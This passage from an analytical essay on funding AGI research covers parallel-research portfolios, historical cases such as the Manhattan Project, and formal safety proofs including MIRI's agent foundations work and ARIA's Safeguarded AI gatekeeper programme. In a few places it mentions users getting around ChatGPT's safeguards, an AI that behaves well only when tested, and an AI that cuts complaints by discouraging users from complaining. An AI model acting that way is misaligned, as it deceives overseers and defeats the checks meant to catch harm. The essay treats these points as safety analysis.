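When success is less likely, the best number of trials can be very large. Scherer considers trials that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, where a success is worth $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials must happen in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If the funder can spread them over two years and stop when one succeeds, the most profitable plan allows up to 174 trials and gives an 83% chance. A second round raises profit substantially, but further rounds add little. Legg's parent, which drops teams and takes on new ones, would be running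 several rounds. In earlier work Scherer found that the cheapest schedule starts with few projects and adds more in each round if none has worked, whereas a venture capital firm usually starts with many companies and narrows down.

### Designs that fail together

Suppose a funder backs five teams, each with a 10% chance of success. If the teams succeed or fail independently, all five fail with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one success is 41%.

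AGI teams may share a paradigm, a general approach such as large neural networks. Suppose all five rely on one paradigm that has a 50% chance of being a dead end, and each team has a 20% chance of success otherwise. Each team still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 34%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of teams and other paradigms, keeping each team's chance at 10%.

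| Chance that the shared paradigm is a dead end | One team | Five teams | Twenty teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 34% | 49% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% | 20% |

Adding teams cannot raise the chance of success above the chance that the paradigm works. In the last row, going from five teams to twenty barely raises the chance of success.

A funder can recover part of the loss by moving some teams to another paradigm. If three teams work on one paradigm and two on another, and each paradigm independently has a 50% chance of being a dead end, the chance of success rises from 34% to 38%. A team with an unusual design can be valuable even if it is less promising than the others. When four teams already share a paradigm with a 50% chance of being a dead end, a fifth team on an unrelated design needs only about a 6% chance of success to add as much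 as a fifth team on the shared paradigm.

Competition does not produce this variety by itself. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) compares the projects that two rival teams choose with those that would be best for society. It assumes that society benefits only from the best result and that the winner takes the whole reward. Under fairly general conditions, the rivals choose projects that are too similar.

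An example with invented numbers shows why. Two companies use the same popular design, which has a 50% chance of working for both and otherwise works for neither. They split the prize if both succeed, so each expects a quarter of it. If one company switches to an unrelated design with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one company succeeds rises from 50% to 65%. But the switching company's expected share of the prize would fall from 25% to 22.5%, so it stays with the popular design. Switching helps society most when the rival fails, and it also gives the rival more chances to win alone, but a company has no reason to value its rival's wins.

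Dasgupta and Maskin also find that winner-takes-all competition leads teams to spend too much and often to take too much risk. A team that narrowly loses gets nothing, so each team will spend more to improve its chance of winning, even when a rival would have produced a nearly identical result.

Legg's plan has an advantage over an open market because a parent that owns part of every team doesn't care which of them wins, so it can pay some of them to try unpopular designs. The parent could easily lose this advantage by keeping whichever teams make the most visible progress. The teams would then again be competing only to win, and each would have a reason to copy the design that seems to be ahead. Another risk, which Scherer raises, is that one organisation running all the trials may favour certain broad approaches, so that more of the trials duplicate each other.

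### The chance of being first on a fixed budget

Legg's funder needs a team to succeed before outside developers do. Suppose each team has the same small chance of success every month, however long it has already worked. If the funder has n teams that each succeed at rate a, and outside developers together succeed at rate L, the funder's chance of being first is

q = na / (na + L)

One funded team competing with 19 equal outside teams has a 5% chance of building AGI first. Five funded teams against the same 19 have a 5/24 chance, or 21%, which is slightly less than five times as high because the funded teams also compete with each other. Adding the four teams also shortens the expected wait for AGI, from 5 years to about 4 years and 2 months if each team has a 1% chance of success per year.

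But the comparison between 5% and 21% is unfair to the single team. Five teams as strong as the original cost five times as much, and a funder with that much money could have given it all to the single team. A fair comparison keeps the total budget fixed, as the next table does for five equal teams under different assumptions about how a team's rate of success depends on its budget. In every row, a single team with the whole budget has a 5% chance of being first.

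| Effect of a team's budget on its rate | Combined rate of five teams (one team = 1) | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is proportional to budget | 1 | 5% |
| Rate grows with the square root of budget | 2.24 | 10.5% |
| Rate grows with the square of budget | 0.2 | 1% |
| A team needs a quarter of the total budget to have any chance | 0 | 0% |

If a team's chance of success is proportional to its funding, splitting the money among more teams does not raise the overall chance. Splitting helps if large teams waste a greater share of their money than small ones, and hurts if scale itself makes research more productive. If success requires a minimum budget and splitting leaves every team below it, they all fail. Dasgupta and Maskin recognise, as an exception, that society should pursue only one project if the benefits of scale outweigh those of diversification.

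Dividing the budget to guard against dead ends barely raises the funder's chance of being first. Suppose each design has a 50% chance of being a dead end, independently of the others, and the outsiders still succeed at their steady rate. With proportional returns, a funder who puts everything into one design has a 2.50% chance of being first. Dividing the money equally between two designs raises this to 2.53%. Backing two makes the funder much more likely to have at least one that works, but each gets half the money, and outsiders will probably finish first anyway.

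The case for a portfolio on a fixed budget therefore depends on dropping teams whose designs fail. Suppose the parent spends a quarter of its money on trials of five designs, learns which are dead ends, and puts the rest into one that works. Its chance of being first rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%. If the trials used half the budget, its chance would still be about 2.5%. This calculation ignores the time trials take and the chance that their results are wrong, so in practice they would have to cost less than half the budget for the portfolio to help.

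### The Manhattan Project

The wartime American atomic bomb project is the standard example of parallel research, and Nelson used it too. In 1942 the project needed uranium-235 or plutonium, and several methods of producing them had been proposed. James Conant, one of the scientists who oversaw the work, warned that discarding methods too early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". On 23 May the committee in charge recommended developing four methods as fast as possible because, according to Gosling's official history, it could not identify a clear front-runner. Scherer, who counts five approaches at this stage, puts the expected cost of each at about $100 million.

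The committee was right to distrust its own ranking. It had considered giving all the money to the electromagnetic method, then in the lead, until Conant talked its members out of it. In December 1941 the centrifuge had been one of the two most promising ways to separate uranium. By November 1942 the project had cancelled plans for a centrifuge production plant because vibration kept breaking the machines, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. Army support for the centrifuge ended in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum. Yet Scherer writes that after the war it became the preferred method of poorer countries. A design can fail in one project because the engineering is not ready, and a parent that drops it at that point learns little about its long-term promise.

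The Manhattan Project did not follow Nelson's advice about cheap trials. Its leaders decided by November 1942 to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). When General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked how accurately the scientists could estimate the material needed for a bomb, they said within a factor of ten, which he compared to telling a caterer to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

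In the spring of 1944, the Manhattan Project's uranium plants were not enriching uranium enough, and its plutonium route was also in trouble. The main bomb design, the gun, fired one piece of material into another. But the first reactor-made plutonium underwent spontaneous fission five times as fast as earlier samples had, so a plutonium gun would have started its chain reaction too soon and fizzled. This left the project with no workable design for a plutonium bomb, while it still lacked enough enriched uranium for a gun.

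Two backup methods saved the Manhattan Project. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, had kept a small group working on implosion, a much less familiar design that squeezes a plutonium core with explosives. He moved most of the laboratory's resources to it in two weeks. To enrich uranium, Leslie Groves, the project's director, adopted thermal diffusion, a method the project had earlier passed over but Philip Abelson was developing separately for the Navy. Groves gave contractors 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.

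The project then used the uranium methods in sequence rather than as rivals. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* concludes that it took all three plants to make enough material for the one uranium bomb of the war. The probability formulas above describe this part of the project badly because they treat each team as a separate chance of complete success, whereas no single method here would have produced enough enriched uranium in time.

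Lenfle explains that the plants could be combined because they all produced enriched uranium, so one could feed another without a redesign. Combining them also required leaders who could see the whole project and move people and material around. AGI teams with different designs would usually find it harder to combine their systems, although they could share data, software and ideas. A parent with venture capital stakes in separate companies might not have the power to make them share. Legg's plan would need contracts that grant this power, and the companies' other investors would have to agree.

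The case is also unusual. The government gave the project almost unlimited money, and people study it because it succeeded. Scherer admits that nobody has systematic evidence of how widely developers use parallel research, although he thinks the famous cases are probably typical.

### Vaccines and fusion

Operation Warp Speed, the United States government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, came closer to meeting Nelson's conditions. From May 2020 it supported six main candidates, two for each of three technologies: messenger RNA, viral vectors and proteins. Pfizer paid for its own development and received only an order for doses. American regulators authorised both messenger RNA vaccines in December 2020 and one of the viral-vector vaccines in February 2021. No messenger RNA vaccine had reached the market before, so a cautious official who had to choose one technology in May 2020 could reasonably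 have chosen an older one and waited longer for a vaccine.

The trials were expensive, but another month of the pandemic would have cost far more. They were also very informative, because researchers gave tens of thousands of volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and counted how many in each group fell ill. But the candidates were not fully independent. All six trained the immune system on the virus's spike protein, so they might all have failed if it had been a poor target. The programme also gained from having several successful vaccines, since more factories could then supply doses, whereas a funder in a first-mover race gains little from a second success.

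People who oppose a single AGI project sometimes cite nuclear fusion as a warning. They say that researchers in the 1960s tried many designs and learned quickly, until governments concentrated their money on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, and progress became very slow. On this view, researchers may have missed better, smaller designs because the tokamak's supporters had won the funding. Others reply that progress slowed because fusion is hard. Today's fusion start-ups benefit from magnets, materials and electronics that were unavailable in the 1960s, and governments may have concentrated funding because experiments were expensive, rather than the other way round.

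The history of fusion only partly fits the warning. Tokamaks attracted money because Soviet results with them in the late 1960s were much better than anyone else's, and their performance kept improving for decades. Other designs also survived. In December 2022, an American weapons laboratory used lasers, not a tokamak, in the first laboratory experiment where fusion released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Broader funding might still have found something better, but we cannot rerun the history of fusion to check.

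### Whether AGI trials are cheap and informative

In 2009, trying out an AGI design seemed cheap. At the $100,000 per person-year implied by the post about Vicarious, five teams of ten people would have cost $5 million a year. A funder who expected AGI to transform the world could have paid for dozens of such trials and still found them cheap compared with the expected benefits.

That estimate covers people thinking and programming on ordinary computers. By 2026 a leading model needs computing hardware worth billions of dollars, and few funders could give five teams that much each. If a trial means training a full-size model, almost no funder meets Nelson's condition, and the minimum budget in the last row of the table above becomes a serious obstacle.

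A trial can be much smaller. Companies often train small models first and use the results to predict how a large one will perform. DuPont did something similar in its search for nylon. Scherer recounts that the company made 81 compounds in 1934 and took only five into further experiments. Small trials work best when researchers already know how a design behaves as it grows. They don't know this for a truly new design, so small trials are least informative for the teams that would add variety to a portfolio. Neural networks became much more impressive with more data and computing power than researchers in 2009 usually had, so a parent that judged them by small trials then might well have dropped them.

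Teams can also share hardware, which weakens the objection about scale. The same data centre can train many kinds of model, whereas a uranium plant was useful for only one method. A parent could let its teams take turns, as in Scherer's cheaper plan of running trials one after another. If a full-size training run takes four months, five designs would need 20 months on one cluster or four months on five. Using one cluster would save the parent most of the hardware cost but add 16 months, a long time in a field where the median leading model has stayed ahead for about seven weeks.

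Most laboratories already use large neural networks. Dasgupta and Maskin's argument suggests that this convergence is excessive, because a company that tries something else carries most of the risk while everyone shares the benefit. But sensible developers would also converge after successful trials. Once a design has worked repeatedly, the chance that it is a dead end falls, and so does the value of variety. In the earlier table, a 10% chance of a dead end lowers five teams' chance of success by only about one percentage point compared with full independence. How much a funder should pay for other designs depends on whether large neural networks can reach AGI, which their success so far has not settled.

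An unusual design may still be a small funder's best chance of being first. Suppose all 19 outside developers use a paradigm with a 50% chance of being a dead end. If the funder's team uses the same paradigm, it has a 2.5% chance of being first. Now suppose the funder backs an unrelated design that has only a 10% chance of working at all and, if it works, succeeds at half the usual rate. Its chance of being first is about 5.1%, nearly all of it from cases where the outsiders' paradigm fails. This assumes the outsiders never change course, but a few good results would probably persuade them to copy the new design with much larger budgets. The funder would then keep its advantage only if its team could complete most of the development before they noticed.

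## Proving a design safe before building it

Legg's other objection to the Singularity Institute's plan was that a team which must prove its design correct has to turn down ideas that its rivals can use. Whether a funder should accept that disadvantage depends on what the funder gains from a proof.

### The parts of a safety proof

A safety proof needs a formal requirement, which defines mathematically what must never happen, and a model of the world, which describes how the system's actions change its surroundings. The proof shows that the system meets the requirement in every situation the model allows.

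Suppose a pump fills a water tank, and the water must never rise above 100 centimetres. In the model, the pump adds at most 10 centimetres in any minute when it runs, and nothing else raises the water. The controller reads the level at the start of each minute and runs the pump for that minute only if the water is at 90 centimetres or below.

Suppose the water is at or below 100 centimetres when a minute starts. If it is at 90 or below, the pump adds at most 10, so the water cannot pass 100. If it is above 90, the pump stays off and the water cannot rise. Either way, the water is within the limit when the next minute starts, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute. Testing could never establish this, because a test covers only a finite number of minutes.

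Now suppose the tank has no lid and heavy rain can add 2 centimetres a minute. Water that starts at 90 centimetres can reach 102. The proof is correct, but only for a tank with a lid. Choosing a lower threshold would not fix the design, because rain keeps raising the water while the pump is off. The engineers need a different design, with an overflow pipe.

The requirement can also leave something out. If it is only that the water must stay below 100 centimetres, a controller that never runs the pump meets it but leaves the town without drinking water.

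If the engineers think there is a 10% chance that their model is wrong in a way that matters, the proof assures safety in only 90% of cases. If x is the chance that the system is safe anyway when the model is wrong, the overall chance of safety is 0.9 + 0.1x. This is the quantity s from the earlier comparison of funding plans, which gave the centralised plan an s of 0.95. A flawless proof reaches that figure here only if x is at least one half. If there is also an independent 10% chance that the requirement omits something important, the proof assures safety in only 81% of cases.

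Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a version of this calculation for systems that run for a long time. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers n steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand per day, that is 97% for a month and 69% for a year. For 99% confidence over ten years, ε would have to be about one in 360,000 per day. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps only if people improve the model between periods, because otherwise twelve one-month approvals carry the same total risk as one approval for a year.

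### Premises of the case for proof

People who want proof before building usually start from the danger of an error that nobody can correct. If there is a first-mover effect, the builders of the first system never get to release a corrected version. But a mistake in the requirement or the world model would be just as permanent, and a proof does not protect against either. If AI systems gain power gradually, builders can learn from the failures of weak ones, as engineers normally do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory, but engineers presumably developed some of that theory by studying collapsed bridges, and someone with only one attempt cannot learn that way.

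Another premise is that testing cannot show a system is safe once its abilities exceed what the tests cover. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. Even in simple cases, tests establish less than people tend to assume. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car which completes a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This overstates the evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without failing. To establish a lower failure rate with 95% confidence, the car would need to drive about three million miles without failing, in the conditions it will meet in use.

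However, the world model needs testing too. Somebody has to measure how fast the pump runs and check whether the tank has a lid. A proof lets engineers test the model instead of the system, which clearly helps if the model is much simpler. For an AGI, the model would have to include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an AGI. They propose that the model allow each person a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier require safety for all of them. Widening the set makes the guarantee more trustworthy but lets fewer actions pass. If the model allows people to react in any way at all, an AI can prove almost none of its possible actions harmless.

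A third reason to prove a design safe before building it is that a safe design may need foundations that nobody can add later, as Yudkowsky believed about Friendliness. If he was right, a funder who waits for a working design will have to start again to get a safe one. The scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues propose doesn't depend on this belief, because a verifier checks what the AI proposes to do before anything acts on it, however developers produced the AI. A funder can therefore want proofs without accepting the Institute's order of work, in which theory comes before design.

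Some critics go further and argue that mathematics rules out safety proofs for advanced AI. In a much-reported paper, Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI avoids unsafe actions. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, questions press coverage that took the result to mean nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences. Theorems of this kind show that no single method can judge every possible program correctly. Yudkowsky's point about bridges applies here too, because builders need only one design that they can prove safe.

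In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a different incompatibility, that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human capability. These definitions are very strict. A system that matched people at everything except a few contrived puzzles would not count as an AGI, though most funders would be very pleased with it.

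### How an AI could trust its successor

The Institute wanted guarantees that would still hold after an AI rewrote its own code. Its researchers found that such guarantees are hard to get even in an idealised setting with a clear requirement and unlimited computing power.

An AI could be designed to take an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Before replacing itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, it must prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It cannot check those actions one by one, because it cannot predict everything a faster reasoner will think of. Instead, it needs the general principle that whatever these axioms prove is true.

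A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step. If a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves the statement "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", it must also prove P. Axioms that proved this statement for every P would therefore prove everything, including false statements. So a consistent AI of this kind cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

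The AI could give its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove reliable. But the successor would need even weaker axioms for its own successor, and so on. An AI that starts with ten levels of axioms runs out after at most ten replacements, too few for a system meant to improve itself thousands of times.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, when MIRI made such questions its main focus under the name "agent foundations". MIRI's researchers found partial ways around it. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an algorithm called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It can have a kind of justified confidence in its own future beliefs, close to what Löb's theorem forbids for proofs, but it needs far too much computing time to be practical. Even a complete solution would have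 left open what the requirement should be, because an AI can pass a bad requirement to its successors as reliably as a good one.

From 2017, MIRI shifted its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering, and in 2024 it made policy and communication its priority. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, explains that the organisation had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time. That summer the agent foundations researchers left. One of them, Abram Demski, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team (abramdemski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) judged that research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" and said an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend frontier AI research. MIRI still supports some alignment research.

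MIRI's stated reason is lack of time, and it has not claimed that guarantees are impossible. In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that the agent foundations team was "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency in AI. This opinion is compatible with MIRI's stated reason, since good research can still come too late.

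Legg predicted in 2009 that the plan would almost certainly fail, and his prediction looks correct, since MIRI did not produce a provably safe AGI design. The evidence for his explanation is weaker. MIRI was always small, so we can't tell from its record what a hundred times as many researchers would have achieved. It also never had a design that the proof requirement could slow down. MIRI's new aim, a halt, is harder in one respect, because it fails unless nearly everyone capable of building advanced AI takes part.

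### Proof-carrying code and guaranteed safe AI

As MIRI was giving up, other researchers became more optimistic about proof, mainly because AI was getting better at mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that neural networks do the learning and that other AI tools then turn what the networks learned into ordinary code. Each program would carry a proof that it meets its requirement, and chips would run only programs with valid proofs.

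Their example is a terrorist group that wants to design a virus with AI and spread it with drones. The design software would not produce anything without a proof that it was harmless to people. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would also require proofs, so the group would have to get past all three barriers.

A major advantage of this scheme is that people don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof. Finding one can take an enormous search, but checking it is quick and mechanical, and a correct checker will reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, however clever the AI that produced it. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python.

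They also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, they infer, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This inference goes too far, because the theorem shows only that the axioms allow a violation, and the real world may still rule it out. If the axioms for the water tank omitted its lid, for example, there would be no proof against overflow from rain, yet the real tank would be safe. A proof may also exist but be too long to find. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check them one at a time.

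The proposal has two further weaknesses as a plan for a funder. No single funder could carry it out, because every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to obey the rule, and an international body would presumably have to enforce it. Tegmark and Omohundro also admit that an AI may need to be at the level of AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method would not be ready until after the AGI it is supposed to control had been built. They hope that separate AI tools for studying the inside of neural networks can convert the knowledge sooner.

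*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro helped write, is more modest. Its definition covers upper limits on the probability of harm as well as full proofs, and it treats different approaches as a portfolio. It also ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table compares the lowest- and highest-ranked versions with the water tank.

| Part | In the water tank | A weak version | The strongest version |
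|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Only the pump raises the water, by at most 10 cm a minute | A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect | None necessary, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
| Requirement | The water never passes 100 cm | A group of people judge by intuition | A complete statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier | The argument about one minute and the next | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

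The tank overflowed despite having the strongest kind of verifier, because the world model had a fault. A funder who pays for better proofs but not for better models and requirements may therefore get very little extra safety.

Requirements are easy to write for narrow tasks, and engineers already write them for robots that must avoid collisions and for medical device software. They are much harder to write for a system that can do almost anything. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could substitute something they can measure, such as how often users complain. But an AI built to minimise complaints may do so without reducing harm, for example by discouraging users from complaining.

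### Objections about the physical world

The most detailed criticism is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has yet produced a formal guarantee about how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool ruled out certain faults in the program but could not rule out a broken transistor or guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, removing every software fault would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

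Biology is harder still. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that scientists cannot prove in general that a new DNA sequence is harmless because they don't know what much of human RNA does. Even a perfect model would need data on the body in question. Dickson notes that Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes.

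A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a proposal nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. The correction is fair, and a machine that can't make anything on a list of known dangers would be useful. But an AI that can design new pathogens is dangerous because its designs won't be on the list, and the narrow guarantee is feasible because it leaves out this hard part of the problem.

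The world models may also rest on physics that turns out to be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel's worry that a proof could become irrelevant whenever physicists revise their theories. Supporters of proof have the better argument here, because current physics is extremely accurate in the conditions where computers operate, and a requirement can forbid the system to leave those conditions. More seriously, Goertzel suspects that people could give such a proof only for an imaginary AGI that needs infeasible amounts of computing power. MIRI's research on logical induction had reached roughly that point.

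Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor.
- An AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. If it can predict the world well enough for that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

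The last answer is right, and it gives a funder a good reason to pay for formal models even if nobody ever completes a proof. The argument from dangerous AIs is weaker, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to success, while a defender who wants a guarantee needs a model that covers them all. The AI's knowledge might also exist only inside the AI, in a form people can't read.

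Supporters also say that the slow spread of formal methods so far is a poor guide to the next decade, because attackers and AI provers are both becoming much more capable. That may well be true of software, but it doesn't help with the biology.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, has tried to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*, started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only when the action can be shown to meet a requirement, and to persuade the world that powerful AI should be used only in this way.

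The plan had three parts. Several teams would write the mathematical languages and software tools. One non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing an energy grid or running clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began this work.

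ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop most of the needed skills anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools. It also dropped the second round of physical applications, though the existing projects could finish. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the programme's revised plan of May 2026. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*).

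The programme now has two parts, tools and applications, and should end in late 2027. For the applications, ARIA is paying eight projects £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that important software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for one week, and everyone reviews it in the final week (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). In November 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals.

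The results so far are preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the supply processes, and is now testing applications with companies. ARIA doesn't claim a safety guarantee for any general-purpose AI. It has shifted its focus to cybersecurity, where even critics welcome proof. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

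A funder who insists on proof doesn't have to rely on one team. ARIA funds a portfolio of teams with a single proof-based aim, a combination that neither Legg nor the Institute proposed. Its 22 listed theory projects are all supposed to contribute to one roughly dissertation-length document that defines the programme's mathematical languages. A further £14.2 million call for software tools expected to fund three to six teams.

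The 22 projects are less independent than they may appear. Ammann describes the theory work as a bet on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics suited to describing how parts fit together. If that is the wrong foundation, many of the projects will become less useful at once, just as AGI teams that share a dead-end paradigm fail together.

### Proofs written by machines

Until recently, proofs about software were very expensive. Researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. At $100,000 per person-year, that is about $290 per line, which few developers could afford. The seL4 project maintains that its proofs remain unrivalled among operating system kernels, partly because they extend down to the binary code that the processor runs.

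AI has begun to change this. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues in which language models had to write a program and a proof of its correctness for each of 12,504 formal requirements. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, but on only 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language for general mathematics. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

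These results weaken Legg's objection for any part of a system that has a clear requirement. If a machine can write the proof overnight, requiring one barely constrains a team. But the benchmark gave the models their requirements, and the zlib proof establishes only what its requirement covers. A program that compressed nothing and left every file unchanged would also meet that requirement, because it would return the original each time.

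Making proofs easier to find therefore shifts most of the effort to the requirement and the model. Suppose that finding proofs takes 80% of the effort in a project. If AI reduces that part a hundredfold, the total effort falls to 20.8% of what it was, and nearly all of what remains is work on requirements and assumptions. Ammann expects something similar, and part of the programme's funding goes to ways of helping people write and check requirements. AI can suggest requirements or look for cases where two versions differ, but people still have to decide which version they want.

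Even in cybersecurity, where the model only has to describe a computer and its inputs, ARIA warns that a requirement may be incomplete or that attackers may use a route nobody considered, so it hires an attacking team. The proofs also don't cover tricks played on staff, badly configured systems or tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that the attacks they do cover account for only 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

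Nobody knows how to write the requirement that an AGI would have to be proved to meet. Machine-written proofs could make the software around an AGI much harder to break, including the software that confines it while people study it. Using proofs this way would not slow a team down much. But the team would still have no proof that the AGI's aims are good, which was the guarantee the Institute most wanted.

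## Selecting teams by progress and adding safety later

A funder who does not require proof of safety in advance still needs a way to end up with a safe system. Legg's plan is to drop teams that fail to make progress, then make the leading design as safe as possible once it emerges. The progress reviews therefore determine who will be running the leading team when the safety work begins.

### How reviews can select against caution

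Suppose half the teams in a portfolio are careful. They test thoroughly and fix problems before moving on, which slows them down. Suppose also that a careful team has a 40% chance of surviving each review and a careless team has a 60% chance. After three reviews, 6.4% of the careful teams (0.4³) and 21.6% of the careless ones (0.6³) remain, so careful teams make up 23% of the survivors.

This can happen even if nobody at the parent prefers careless teams. Each review multiplies the ratio of careful to careless teams by two-thirds, so after five reviews the careful share is only 12%. Even with survival chances of 0.48 for careful teams and 0.52 for careless ones, the careful share would fall to 31% after ten reviews.

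Legg's parent also takes on new teams. If it fills every vacancy and half the new teams are careful, the careful share of the whole portfolio settles at 40%. This helps less than it seems to, because the team that makes serious progress has probably survived several reviews. Among teams that have survived three, the careful share is still 23%.

### When care goes with skill

Care may also be a sign of skill. A team that checks its work finds its mistakes sooner and is more likely to know why an experiment succeeded. If careful teams had the 0.6 chance of passing each review and careless teams the 0.4, careful teams would make up 77% of the survivors after three reviews.

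Both effects can occur at once. In the next example, care sets every team back ten percentage points at each review, but skill matters much more.

| Chance of surviving a review | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled team | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Unskilled team | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose 80% of the careful teams are skilled, but only 30% of the careless ones are. The careful share rises from 50% to 59% after three reviews, because the reviews mostly remove unskilled teams, and most of those are careless. The share then falls, reaching 48% after eight reviews. By that point nearly all the surviving teams are skilled, so the reviews mainly separate skilled careful teams from skilled careless ones. A funder who hopes that care goes with skill therefore benefits from the early reviews but loses that benefit if the reviews continue.

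The parent's measure of progress determines which case is closer to the truth. Requiring frequent demonstrations favours teams that cut corners, while having another team reproduce each result favours teams that check their work. Neither method rewards teams for attending to dangers that appear only in much more capable systems, because a team that ignores those dangers will look just as skilled until it builds such a system.

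### Milestones that include safety

A parent can make safety a condition of further funding. Suppose that at each review a team must pass a safety test as well as show progress, and that careful teams pass the test 90% of the time and careless ones 50%. A careful team then has a 36% chance of surviving each review and a careless team 30%, and after three reviews careful teams are 63% of the survivors. Careless teams are 1.5 times as likely to show enough progress, so selection favours careful teams only if they pass the safety test more than 1.5 times as often as careless ones.

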